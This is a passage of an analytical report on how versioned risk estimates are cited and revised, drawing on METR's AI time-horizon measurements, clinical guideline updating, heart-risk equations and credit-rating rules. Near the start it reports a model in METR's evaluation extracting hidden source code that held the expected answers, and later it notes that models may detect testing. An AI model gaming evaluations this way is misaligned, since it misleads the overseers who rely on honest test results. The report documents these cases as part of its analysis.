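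In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the results for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time people need. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's time horizons use the same 228 tasks as version 1.1, so a citation also has to include who calculated them.

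The scoring rules can matter as much as the formula. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR (2026) reported that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. For example, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. The method includes the rule for counting such runs as successes or failures, which the label "1.1" doesn't specify.

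### The world, the evidence and the method

A published figure can change for three reasons. The world may have changed, for example because a developer released a stronger model. The evidence may have changed, as when a company finds an incident from months ago. Or the researchers may have changed their method. Only a change in the world means that the danger has grown or shrunk.

With METR's figures, the size of the mistake a reader can make is easy to calculate. Someone who takes GPT-5's 138 minutes from version 1.0 and Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes from version 1.1 will conclude that the best models improved 2.3-fold between the two releases. METR tested GPT-5 again under version 1.1 and got 214 minutes, so the increase has two parts:

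*320 / 138 = (214 / 138) × (320 / 214), or about 2.3 = 1.55 × 1.5*

The 1.55 compares GPT-5 with itself and so has nothing to do with progress in AI. The 1.5 compares two models on the same test and is version 1.1's measure of the progress between them. Running an old case under a new method separates the two. (Doctors need the same kind of comparison when they replace an equation for heart risk, and rating agencies when a new method affects their existing ratings.)

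But the new method's effect on one model can't be used to convert the results of others, because it was +55% for GPT-5, +11% for Opus 4.5 and negative for GPT-4. Under version 1.0, the progress from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 would have been 2.1-fold instead of 1.5-fold. The 19 models that METR did not test again therefore have no reliable equivalent in version 1.1. One of METR's more reassuring results, the unchanged doubling time since 2019, is also weaker because METR calculated it by combining new figures with version 1.0 figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's time horizon fell by between a third and more than half under the new version, and those of the older models might have fallen too.

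A new test run also adds evidence, since a model doesn't succeed at exactly the same tasks each time. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to this random variation. The new testing software was a small part of the change. METR ran the 170 old tasks for five models on both the old and the new software. Opus 4.5 got 289 minutes on the old software and 270 on the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 122 and 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 differed significantly, and both did better on the old software. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, the results almost matched.

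The March correction is easier to explain because the whole change came from the method. METR applied a different calculation to results it already had, which it could do because it had kept the result of each attempt. A group that keeps only its final figures can't recalculate them this way, and if the old model has been withdrawn, it can't repeat the test either. Before two older models became unavailable, METR ran them on the new tasks, which is worth doing whenever a developer announces a withdrawal.

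Agreement between two versions is not necessarily independent confirmation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 individual runs that appear in both versions of METR's data, and a fault in any shared task would be present in both.

Researchers can keep part of an old survey's method in a new survey, since they can't go back and ask people for the opinions they held in 2022. AI Impacts did this in 2023, so readers can check whether the 13-year shift in the forecast came from changes in how it ran the survey. Respondents from the four added conferences and journals had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the larger sample probably didn't cause the shift.

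The form of the question could have been a more serious problem. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year in which machines would reach a given probability of doing every task, and asked the other half for the probability by a given year. In 2023, answers to the first form put a 50% chance 17 years away and answers to the second put it 34 years away, a difference larger than the shift between the surveys. If AI Impacts had used one form in 2022 and the other in 2023, readers could not have inferred from the shift that opinions had changed. But it used both forms each time, and even the 34 years was shorter than the 37 years from the combined 2022 answers. Researchers saw the launch of ChatGPT and a year of fast progress between the two surveys, and they most likely changed their minds because of this new evidence.

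Forecasts of a measurement are also tied to a version. On January 14, 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, though by March she considered that much too low. METR released version 1.1 two weeks after her prediction and corrected the formula in March. Since May, METR has warned on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so version 1.1 can't properly test her prediction. In November, METR published another update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, this update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Cotra's prediction could therefore be right on one set of tasks and wrong on another.

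### What a citation needs

For a reader to find the exact figure and notice when a newer one exists, a citation needs at least four details:

- **The edition.** For a survey, this is the wave and the dates on which people answered. For a test, it is the version number and the date of any later correction without a number of its own.
- **The question or table.** For a survey this includes the wording, and whether the figure is a median or a mean.
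- **The model version.** METR's table has two releases of GPT-4. Its log lists "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", and OpenAI gave it two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol to test. A name such as "GPT-4" may not identify what METR measured.
- **An archived copy.** This is a dated copy of the page or file that will not change when the publisher edits the original.

The journal version of the AI Impacts paper has a DOI, a permanent identifier that still leads to the article if the publisher moves it. The DOI identifies the article but not the survey question that produced a figure. It also doesn't lead to what AI Impacts has published separately about the survey, including a December 2024 reanalysis and October 2025 answers to questions about its methods.

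A link to METR's web page always shows the latest figures, which may differ from those the writer saw. Metavert handles this well by naming the version, giving October 6, 2026 as the access date, and noting that the last update in METR's log was from May 8, so readers can tell that the figures include the March correction. The citation lacks only an archived copy, which would protect against unlogged changes. METR also publishes its data and code in a public repository that gives every saved state its own identifier, so a writer can cite the exact data behind a figure.

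The table shows what these details add to two ordinary citations.

| Short citation | Citation that identifies the figure |
|---|---|
| Grace et al., 2024: 5% chance of human extinction | AI Impacts survey, answers from October 5–24, 2023; question on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment; median 5%; journal version of October 2025, with its DOI |
| METR, 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, 11 hours 59 minutes (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours); Time Horizon 1.1, all tasks, after the correction of March 3, 2026; archived copy of METR's page, with its date |

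## How clinical guidelines detect and replace outdated estimates

A reader who knows which version of an estimate they have still needs to know whether it holds today. Medicine has faced this problem for decades with clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on how to prevent or treat a condition. A panel bases a guideline on the trials available at the time, and later trials show that some of the recommendations are wrong or incomplete. Researchers have measured how quickly this happens, and the bodies that issue guidelines have developed procedures for detecting it.

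### How long medical advice lasts

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues, 2001) presented the first published method for checking whether an existing guideline was still valid. The researchers applied it to 17 guidelines from a US government agency that were still in circulation. They surveyed members of the panels that had written the guidelines and searched the literature up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The researchers could not reach a conclusion about the remaining one.

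They estimated from these results that a tenth of such guidelines are out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years. They advised reassessing each guideline every three years.

The two estimates imply that guidelines don't go out of date at a constant rate. Under a constant hazard, the simplest assumption for a forecast with a time limit, a guideline with an even chance of lasting 5.8 years would have a 10% chance of being out of date after only 11 months. The estimate of 3.6 years for reaching that 10% is rough (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.6 years), but even the lower end is far above 11 months. New guidelines were apparently unlikely to go out of date in their first few years but then aged quickly, so a three-year check makes sense.

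Spanish researchers studied how long individual recommendations stay valid. They drew 113 at random from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity, and looked for evidence published in the four years or so since the original literature searches. Clinical experts and a methodologist then judged which of the new studies could change a recommendation. After one year 92% of the recommendations were still valid, and after four years 78% were. About a fifth were out of date within three years, which *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites as a reason for regular updating. The loss was greatest in the first year, so even new recommendations could not be assumed to be current.

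The contrast probably comes from what the researchers counted, since a guideline can be judged valid even when some of its recommendations no longer are. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* uses the example of a heart failure guideline with 37 recommendations to raise the question of how many must be invalid before the whole guideline needs updating. But a patient affected by only one of those recommendations needs that one to be valid, however many of the others are. AI risk reports have the same structure. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 report gave four ratings under a single date, so a check of the report as a whole could miss a rating that no longer holds.

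The Spanish experts and the methodologist also agreed poorly on which studies were important enough to prompt an update. Deciding what is out of date therefore requires judgement, and a different panel would have produced somewhat different survival figures.

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) studied systematic reviews, which guideline panels rely on. A systematic review gathers the trials on a question through a documented search. The researchers took 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for a signal that later trials had changed the findings. A signal could be a result gaining or losing statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in the size of an important effect, or a qualitative change such as new information about harm.

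Fifty-seven of the reviews had a signal, and the median time from publication to a signal was 5.5 years. But 23% had one within two years, and 7% already had one when they were published. Reviews of heart and circulation topics went out of date at almost three times the rate of the others.

These figures depend heavily on the starting date. Within one year of publication, 15% of the reviews had a signal, but only 4% did within one year of the end of the literature search. Reviews typically came out more than a year after their search ended, so a review published last month may rest on a search that ended well over a year ago. Anyone judging how stale an estimate is should count from its evidence cutoff.

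### From the literature search to the new edition

A guideline's evidence cutoff is the date its literature search ended. For the current US guideline on cholesterol and other blood fats, Blumenthal and colleagues (2026) searched from October to December 2024, and the guideline came out on March 13, 2026. In the 15 months between the search and publication, researchers published a large trial called VESALIUS-CV, which found that some patients benefit from lower cholesterol levels than the guideline sets as their goal. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia* (2026), the chair and vice-chair of the writing committee pointed this out in an accompanying comment and listed what future updates should change.

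A guideline panel seems right to state its search cutoff and note the main development since then, rather than reopen the search for every important trial. A panel that kept reopening its search might never finish, and readers lose little if they have both pieces of information.

Surveillance is the search, after a guideline is published, for reasons to change its advice. NICE, which issues guidelines for the health service in England, decides at publication what surveillance each guideline needs. Under the process set out in *Processes and methods for NICE-wide guidance surveillance* (NICE, 2025), staff always consider information that people send in and safety alerts from the medicines regulator. For some guidelines, they also track particular ongoing trials. If the benefits and harms of a treatment are closely balanced and a study could settle the matter, they can plan a review for when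 the results are due.

Finding new evidence and deciding that it warrants an update are separate steps. Some reasons for an update don't involve new trials, such as a change in costs or in the value society places on an outcome. NICE staff write a surveillance report in which they propose revising the guidance, retiring it, merging it into another guideline or leaving it alone, and give their reasons. Recording a decision to leave guidance alone helps readers distinguish advice that somebody has checked from advice that nobody has looked at since publication.

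When NICE revises a guideline, the amount of work depends on whether the meaning changes. Staff can repair a link or update an organisation's name at any time without outside review. NICE calls this routine editorial maintenance in its guideline manual. A substantive change follows the same principles as a new guideline. When NICE replaces a guideline entirely, it consults the public and withdraws the old one. METR's unnumbered correction of March 2026 would have been too large to count as maintenance under this rule.

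The last step is to show readers what has changed. AGREE II, a widely used tool for judging the quality of guidelines, has an item on whether the developers provide a procedure for updating. That item concerns the plan for the future, and it doesn't help a reader who is holding the new edition and wants to know how it differs from the old one. Vernooij, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Items for Updated Clinical Guidelines*, therefore developed a checklist called CheckUp with a panel of 33 specialists. Its 16 items include the following:

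- Readers can distinguish the new version from the previous one.
- The developers explain why they updated the guideline and which sections they reviewed.
- They label each recommendation as new, modified or not changed, and clearly note deleted ones.
- They justify the changes and describe how they searched for new evidence.
- They state how they plan to update the guideline in future.

Few developers did all this before the checklist existed. Vernooij, Martínez García and colleagues (2017), in *Updated clinical guidelines experience major reporting limitations*, applied CheckUp to 60 updated guidelines from 2015. Developers reported the steps that an update shares with a new guideline much better than the steps specific to updating. Most (82%) described their search for new evidence, but only 27% labelled their recommendations, 38% justified the changes, and 40% gave a plan for the next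 update.

Unless a guideline also states which sections the panel reviewed, a "not changed" label could mean either that the panel looked at new evidence and kept its advice or that it copied the old text. The same doubt arises when a company repeats "very low" in successive risk reports.

### Living guidelines

In a living guideline, developers watch continuously for new evidence and update individual recommendations as soon as necessary, without waiting for the next edition. NICE managed its COVID-19 guidelines this way from March 2020. Staff searched for new evidence every week and checked the progress of relevant trials every month. The trigger for an update could be a new study, a change in policy, the withdrawal of a drug, or data showing that the disease had changed.

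*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed all 1,182 recommendations in the 26 guidelines until August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, or about two years. An earlier study of ordinary NICE guidelines had found a median of five years, though it counted whole guidelines rather than individual recommendations. Advice on drugs lasted a median of 335 days, while advice on other treatments lasted 775. NICE took an average of 29 days to publish an update after deciding on it, compared with the 15 months between search and publication for the US cholesterol guideline.

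Two years is surprisingly long for recommendations about a new pandemic disease to last, and the researchers also thought it might be longer than expected. The kind of evidence behind the recommendations may partly explain this. Those based on the committee's consensus lasted a median of 739 days, compared with 321 days for those based on quantitative studies. Questions that have already been studied in trials tend to attract more trials, and the new results soon make the earlier recommendation outdated, while a recommendation based on discussion may stand for years because nobody tests it. This explanation is more plausible than consensus being more accurate, which is unlikely.

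Many AI risk ratings resemble consensus judgments more than trial results. A rating that stays the same across several reports deserves some trust if evaluators tried to overturn it, but very little otherwise.

### A new equation for heart risk

Doctors in the US estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within the next ten years by entering age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other details into an equation. This risk estimate has a rolling horizon, and the equation is its method version. From 2013 doctors used the Pooled Cohort Equations, which were based on studies of about 25,000 people, many done decades ago. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, based on recent health records and studies of more than 3 million people. The new equations leave out race and include kidney function.

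Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024), in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, applied the old and new equations to the same 3,785 people aged 40 to 75, a sample chosen to represent the US population. The average ten-year risk was 8.0% with the old equations and 4.3% with the new ones. For Black adults it fell from 10.9% to 5.1%, and for people aged 70 to 75 from 22.8% to 10.2%. Because both calculations described the same people at the same time, the drop came from changes in the evidence and the method, not in anyone's health.

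The drop had large consequences because doctors use a threshold to decide whom to treat. Under the guidelines at the time, they generally recommended a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, at a ten-year risk of 7.5% or higher. Anderson and colleagues calculated that with the new equations and the old criteria, the number of adults who qualified would fall from 45.4 million to 28.3 million. About 4.1 million people already taking statins would no longer qualify.

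*Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison for 7,765 adults aged 30 to 79. The new equations moved 53% of US adults into a lower risk category and 0.4% into a higher one. If doctors kept the old treatment thresholds, fewer people would receive statins and blood pressure drugs, which could lead to 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

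A more accurate risk equation could lead to more heart attacks if the treatment threshold stays at 7.5%. The old equations overestimated risk, so doctors treated people whose true risk was below the threshold, and many of them benefited. With the corrected estimates, those people would no longer qualify for treatment.

The claim that the new equations are more accurate is based on what later happened to patients. Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, used records of 6,098 people who had joined a long-term study between 2000 and 2002. Over about ten years, 366 of them had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease. The old equations predicted too many events in every risk category. The actual number was 50% to 64% of what they predicted, compared with 81% to 115% of what the new equations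 predicted.

The two sets of equations ranked patients equally well. Given a pair of people, each set assigned the higher risk to the one who had an event sooner about 73% of the time. The old equations were therefore just as useful for identifying which patients were at greatest risk, but they overestimated that risk, so comparing a patient's estimate with a fixed threshold would have led to errors.

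A study by researchers at the health provider Kaiser Permanente, reported by Patient Care Online, found that PREVENT underestimated risk for patients who did not receive statins, and that the older equations were more accurate for them. This is probably because PREVENT is based on recent populations that include many people on statins, which reduce heart attacks. A low estimate may therefore partly reflect the risk with treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without it. An AI developer would make the same mistake by using a low risk estimate for a model with safeguards to argue for removing the safeguards.

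### New thresholds to go with it

Guideline writers changed the thresholds when they adopted the new equations for cholesterol treatment in March 2026. These are the ranges of ten-year risk for each category:

| Category | Pooled Cohort Equations, old thresholds | PREVENT, 2026 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Low | below 5% | below 3% |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% |
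| High | 20% or more | 10% or more |

Doctors now recommend drug treatment for patients at intermediate risk or higher, after discussing it with them, and may consider it for those at borderline risk. Anderson and colleagues found an average risk of 8.0% with the old equations and 4.3% with the new ones. A person with those average risks was in the intermediate category before and is now in the borderline category. Under the old thresholds, the new estimate of 4.3% would have counted as low risk.

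The main treatment threshold fell by a third, from 7.5% to 5%, while the average estimate fell by almost half, so somewhat fewer people should qualify for statins on ten-year risk alone. Murphy and colleagues found this, but other changes in the 2026 guideline raised the total. In *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) applied all the new criteria to a national sample, including 30-year risk for younger adults and automatic eligibility for many people with kidney disease or HIV. They found that 11.2 million more people were eligible.

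| Analysis | Adults | What changed | People eligible for statins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 40–75 | Equations only | 45.4 million → 28.3 million |
| Murphy and colleagues | 45–84 | Full PREVENT equations and ten-year thresholds | 55.2% → 50.4% |
| Murphy and colleagues | 45–84 | Basic PREVENT equations and ten-year thresholds | 55.2% → 54.0% |
| Spitz and colleagues | 30–79 | Equations, thresholds and all other criteria | 39.8% → 54.3% |

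The rows use different samples, so they are not exact steps in one calculation. Still, a writer could cite a sound study to show that PREVENT leads to a large fall in statin eligibility, a small fall or a large rise. The result also depends on which variant of PREVENT is used. The full version includes extra laboratory results and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation, and without them most of the small fall disappears.

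The 7.5% threshold also has a second meaning now. The American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025) gives 7.5% as the ten-year risk from which doctors should start drug treatment for mildly raised blood pressure. This is the risk of all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, as calculated with PREVENT. The old statin threshold of 7.5% applied to a narrower set of events and used different equations, so the same patient can be above one threshold and below the other. Guideline Central (2025) notes the same change in which events are counted between the 2017 and 2025 blood pressure guidelines.

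More than two years passed between the release of PREVENT and the new cholesterol thresholds. A doctor who adopted the equations early had to use them with a threshold chosen for a different method. If that mismatch lasted, it could lead to the estimated 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes. AI companies that tie safeguards to test scores run a similar risk whenever the test changes. Whoever owns the threshold should record which method version it was set for, and reconsider it when a new version appears. Converting the old number isn't enough, because a threshold also reflects how much risk people will accept to avoid the burden of treatment or safeguards.

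### Review by date or by event

The simplest protection against outdated advice is a fixed review date. Of 35 methods handbooks for guideline developers, 14 advise a review within two to three years, according to *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline*. NICE once used a fixed timetable, described in its *Principles of the interim surveillance process and methods*. Staff made a light check two, six and ten years after publication and a more thorough one after four and eight years.

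*When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* (Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues, 2001) points out that a full update on a fixed date can waste effort in a field that changes slowly, while in a fast-changing field the guideline goes out of date before the scheduled review. The survival studies support this. Drug advice for COVID-19 lasted less than half as long as other treatment advice from the same organisation, so no single interval would have suited both. NICE's current process relies mainly on events, and the timing of its planned reviews depends on when new results are likely to appear.

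Event-based review works only if somebody notices the event. NICE's reactive reviews depend partly on outsiders sending in information, and are limited by NICE's capacity. Its COVID-19 team could react quickly because it searched every week, so even the most event-driven system relied on scheduled searches. An organisation that isn't looking for such events can reopen a decision too late, as the UK AI Security Institute did with open internet access in its hacking exercises.

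Constant revision also takes a lot of work. In the Spanish survival study, 43 people spent 1,171 hours checking four guidelines, or nearly 300 hours per guideline. The largest task, which took nearly half of the hours, was initially screening the search results and matching them to recommendations. The searches returned 39,136 references, of which only 951 were pertinent to any recommendation. NICE's *Ensuring that published guidelines are current and accurate* put its collection at more than 350 guidelines. At the Spanish study's rate, checking them all once would take about 100,000 hours.

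Checking more often can also make the conclusions worse. If researchers test a useless drug once, the conventional threshold gives them a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. If they repeat the test after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one such false alarm rises to about 19%. Early results also tend to be too favourable, because trials with good results are published sooner. And doctors have to learn each new recommendation. NICE warned in an older manual that frequent changes would make guidelines difficult to put into practice, and asked developers to balance new evidence against the need for stability.

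These costs come mostly from revising, and selective checking can be much cheaper. Developers of guidelines or risk estimates can look for new evidence often, publish the date of each check, and change an estimate only when the evidence could alter a decision. For AI, the best arrangement is probably to review an estimate after any of a list of triggers, such as a new model, a serious incident or a correction to an important test, and also when it reaches a maximum age, in case nobody noticed a trigger. Using these triggers in a safety case is a separate matter, because changing one estimate there can affect many others.

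### What medicine has that AI lacks

The review intervals used in medicine should not carry over to AI risk estimates. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the longest time horizon of AI models would double more than eight times in a three-year review period. Heart disease changes slowly enough that Murphy and colleagues could test equations from 2023 on people who enrolled more than twenty years earlier. Researchers will not be able to follow the AI models of 2026 through ten years of normal use, because developers will have replaced most of them long before then.

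Outcome data make an even greater difference. In Murphy and colleagues' study, the old equations implied 570 to 730 events, but 366 occurred. With so many events, an error of that size is obvious. Ten years without an AI catastrophe, by contrast, would barely help anyone choose between a yearly risk of 1% and one of 2%, since the chance of no catastrophe in that time is about 90% at 1% and 82% at 2%. Yet these two estimates differ by a factor of two, about as much as the old heart equations' estimates differed from the observed number of events.

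Medicine also has repeated trials of the same treatment. The reviews that Shojania and colleagues examined included a median of 13 studies and 2,663 participants. Unlike doctors, AI evaluators can test the same model in the same situation thousands of times at little cost. But those runs cover only one model, and the next model may behave differently. If a model can tell that it is being tested, the runs may also repeat the same misleading result.

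The gap is smaller for common harms. Cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to compare at least some of the factors in Murray and colleagues' risk model with incident records. If attackers succeeded half as often as the experts had assumed, researchers could correct that factor much as cardiologists corrected the heart equations. There is no such record for the loss of human control over AI, so that estimate has to depend on indirect evidence and judgement, however often someone reviews it.

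## What credit rating agencies must do when a method changes

EU law gives a credit rating agency that changes a method six months to review every rating the change may affect, whereas doctors who adopted the new heart equations early had to wait more than two years for matching thresholds. US law sets no review deadline, but it requires agencies to have procedures for publishing the change and applying it to existing ratings as well as new ones.

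### What a rating means

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how able and willing a borrower is to pay its debts on time. A rating can cover the borrower as a whole or a single bond. S&P Global Ratings (2025), one of the largest agencies, defines AAA as an "extremely strong" capacity to pay, BBB as an "adequate" one, and D as default. Plus and minus signs divide most categories further, and each step on the scale is called a notch.

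The scale is ordinal, meaning it ranks borrowers without measuring the distance between them. According to Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024), a rating does not imply a specific probability of default over any period. Fitch publishes studies of past defaults but warns that future results could differ materially. An investor can conclude that a borrower rated AA is safer than one rated A, but not that the AA borrower has, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of defaulting by 2030.

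Agencies rate borrowers by applying criteria, which are published rules and models. S&P's rating of an insurer depends partly on whether the insurer has enough capital to absorb large losses. In November 2023, S&P raised the mildest of its four stress levels from covering 97.2% of modelled outcomes to covering 99.5% (S&P Global Ratings, *Insurer Risk-Based Capital Adequacy*, 2023). It also recalculated the charges for almost every kind of risk and gave insurers more explicit credit for spreading their risks. An insurer's rating could therefore change even if its business did not. S&P expected about 10% of its insurance ratings to change, mostly by one notch, with more upgrades than downgrades.

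Other changes have affected more ratings or moved them further. A new method for assessing banks led Moody's, another large agency, to review more than 1,000 ratings (GlobalCapital, *Moody's to review more than 1,000 bank ratings*). Moody's also considered downgrading $100 billion of securities backed by company loans, a month after announcing a new method for them. GlobalCapital's *Moody's hits CLOs with $100bn global review for downgrade* gives an expected average fall of two to four notches for some of the highly rated ones.

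A change in someone else's method can have the same effect. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose money if a specified disaster happens, and S&P relied on outside modelling firms to estimate the expected losses. In 2006, the firms revised their calculations for US hurricanes. Two of them added a near-term estimate to their longer-term one, and a third changed its only estimate to cover a nearer period. S&P then changed its own criteria and warned that it might downgrade some bonds (Claims Journal, 2006). Agencies also use each other's ratings. When S&P assesses an insurer that owns bonds S&P does not rate, its criteria let it use another agency's rating of those bonds (S&P Global Ratings, 2023).

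An investor cannot tell from the letters alone why a rating changed, but US and EU rules require agencies to publish much of the missing information.

### The US rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, oversees the rating agencies that register with it. Its Rule 17g-7, reproduced in eCFR's *Disclosure requirements*, requires an agency to publish a form with every rating action. Upgrades and downgrades are rating actions, and so is a decision to leave a rating unchanged after a review. The form's numbered items include:

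- the version of the method that the agency used
- the main assumptions behind the method, and any limits of the data
- whether the borrower, someone else or nobody paid for the rating
- the expected probability of default, and the expected loss if it happens
- the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they proved false, with examples of the effect

The employee responsible for the rating also signs a statement that no other business activities influenced it.

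The required probability is compatible with Fitch's statement that a rating implies none, because the letters show the borrower's rank and the form lists the probability beside them. An AI company that rates a risk "very low" could likewise keep the phrase and add a probability.

The form published for each action may be incomplete by itself. The Japan Credit Rating Agency's *Information Disclosure Form* (2026) for the company Toyoda Gosei refers readers to a news release for the rating, so someone who saved only the form would not have the rating.

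Rule 17g-7 also requires each agency to publish its rating histories free of charge, in a machine-readable file that it updates at least monthly. An agency may leave a new rating action out of this file for up to 12 months if the borrower or the bond's seller paid for the rating, and up to 24 months otherwise. Each entry must include a date, the rating, and a label such as "upgrade", "downgrade" or "withdrawal". The agency must classify the reason for a withdrawal, but not for an upgrade or downgrade, and it need not record the method version. A researcher who plots these histories could therefore mistake a change of criteria for a change in borrowers' creditworthiness, unless they look up the form for each action.

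*Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (2020), the text of Rule 17g-8 in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an agency to have procedures "reasonably designed to ensure" that it applies a material change of method consistently to all current and future ratings that the method covers. These procedures must also ensure that the agency promptly publishes the change, the reason for it, and how likely it is to alter current ratings. The agency must also publish a notice of any significant error it finds that may alter current ratings.

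The rule doesn't set a number of days for applying a new method. For changes in how an agency monitors its ratings, the rule allows a "reasonable" period, which depends partly on how many ratings are affected. But if an agency discovers that a conflict of interest influenced a rating, it has 15 days to revise or confirm the rating. If it does neither, it must put the rating on watch and explain why.

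### The EU rules

The EU regulates agencies through Regulation 1060/2009. In the version published by the European Union (2024), a material change of method goes through these steps:

1. The agency publishes its proposal, with the reasons and implications, and invites comments for one month.
2. On adopting the change, it publishes the new method and the date from which it applies. It immediately discloses which ratings the change is likely to affect, through the same channels it used to distribute them.
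3. It places those ratings under observation and reviews them as soon as possible, within six months at most.
4. If the review shows that the change affects the ratings, it rates them again.

Agencies write these duties into their own policies. Capital Intelligence Ratings (2026), a smaller agency, repeats the one-month consultation almost word for word.

The requirement to use the same channels matters because it gives the people who received a rating a good chance of also receiving the warning about it. The officials in the invented hacking panel example had no such channel.

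An agency that discovers an error in a method must immediately inform the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, and every affected borrower. If the error affects ratings, the agency must also publish it. It then corrects the method and follows the same process of disclosure, observation and review, with the same six-month limit.

With each rating, the agency must also state the method version, the meaning of the rating category, and the dates it first released and last updated the rating. It must review its ratings at least once a year, and its ratings of governments at least every six months. S&P states in its general disclaimer that its opinions hold as of the date it expresses them and that it assumes no obligation to update anything, but EU law still requires the yearly review.

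A "last updated" date may not show whether anyone has reviewed an old rating since. For its ratings of securities backed by company loans, S&P Global Ratings (2022) publishes the date of the last review, including formal reviews that did not change the rating.

| | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Method version | On the form for each rating action | Stated with the rating |
| Dates | Date of each action in the rating history | First release and last update stated with the rating |
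| Notice of a change | Prompt, with the reason and the likelihood of altered ratings | One month's consultation, then immediate disclosure of the ratings likely to be affected |
| Time limit for reviewing old ratings | No fixed number of days | Six months |
| Errors | Prompt notice of significant errors that may alter ratings | Immediate notice to the regulator and affected borrowers, and publication if ratings are affected |

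SEC staff found that some credit rating agencies were not following their own procedures for the Rule 17g-7 forms, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Reviews CRAs' Commitment to Promoting Internal Compliance*.

### Marking ratings that await review

S&P meets the European requirement by attaching the label "under criteria observation" (UCO) to a rating that a new method might change. It announced the label in 2013 and uses it for American ratings too. In October 2022, it labelled ratings of some public mortgage bond programmes on the day it published new criteria for them. According to the notice, reprinted in Bond Case Briefs (2022), the label does not change what the rating means or indicate how likely a change is. S&P removes the label when it finishes the review.

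S&P has a separate label, CreditWatch, for ratings it thinks may soon change, and usually adds the probable direction. A merger can lead to a CreditWatch listing, and so can new criteria if S&P already believes a change is likely. Fitch makes the same distinction. It leaves a rating and its outlook unchanged while the rating is under criteria observation, and uses its own watch label if it can clearly foresee the direction of the change, as Fitch Ratings (2018) explained to colleges and universities. The labels can appear within days, as when Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Places German and Austrian Banks Under Criteria Observation* (2020) came out five days after the new bank criteria.

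Both labels would be useful for AI. A UCO label would suit the 19 models that METR did not retest for version 1.1 of its time horizon. A watch label would have suited Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment after the company changed its interpretation of the incidents behind it.

A label that doesn't show whether a rating may rise or fall can cause worry. Before S&P's 2023 change for insurers, the consultant Stuart Shipperlee told Monte Carlo Today that the UCO label could create uncertainty just as insurers were negotiating their year-end renewals. The Insurer's *S&P takes negative action on 8% of carriers reviewed under new capital* (2024) reports that by April 19, 2024, S&P had reviewed the 63 issuers it had labelled and taken negative action on 8%. Insurance Insider US's *S&P takes positive rating action on 62% of issuers under new criteria* puts positive actions at 62%. The label was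 therefore usually not a bad sign, but it was a useful warning of possible change, since S&P took some action on about 70% of the issuers that had it.

### The coding error at Moody's

In 2006 banks began selling a new investment, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). A CPDO was a company that sold insurance against defaults by firms in an index, for amounts much larger than its own funds. It promised investors two percentage points above a benchmark interest rate for ten years. Moody's had no model for this product, so it started developing a method that summer and gave the first CPDO its highest rating, Aaa, in September. By the end of the year Moody's had rated twelve CPDOs.

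In January 2007, an investment bank's model gave different results from Moody's. An analyst in New York traced the difference to a coding error in the Moody's model. The error had raised the results for eleven of the twelve CPDOs by 1.5 to 3.5 notches. Investors held just under $1 billion of the affected notes.

According to the SEC (2010), a member of the rating committee wrote on January 24 that they would rather minimise the effect on ratings than "allow for the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". Moody's corrected the code on February 12 but did not change the ratings. On April 27, the committee voted against downgrading. The notes were generally performing well, so a downgrade would have had no visible justification unless Moody's announced the error. The committee also considered the agency's reputation, the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and its wish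 not to prove a competitor's criticism right.

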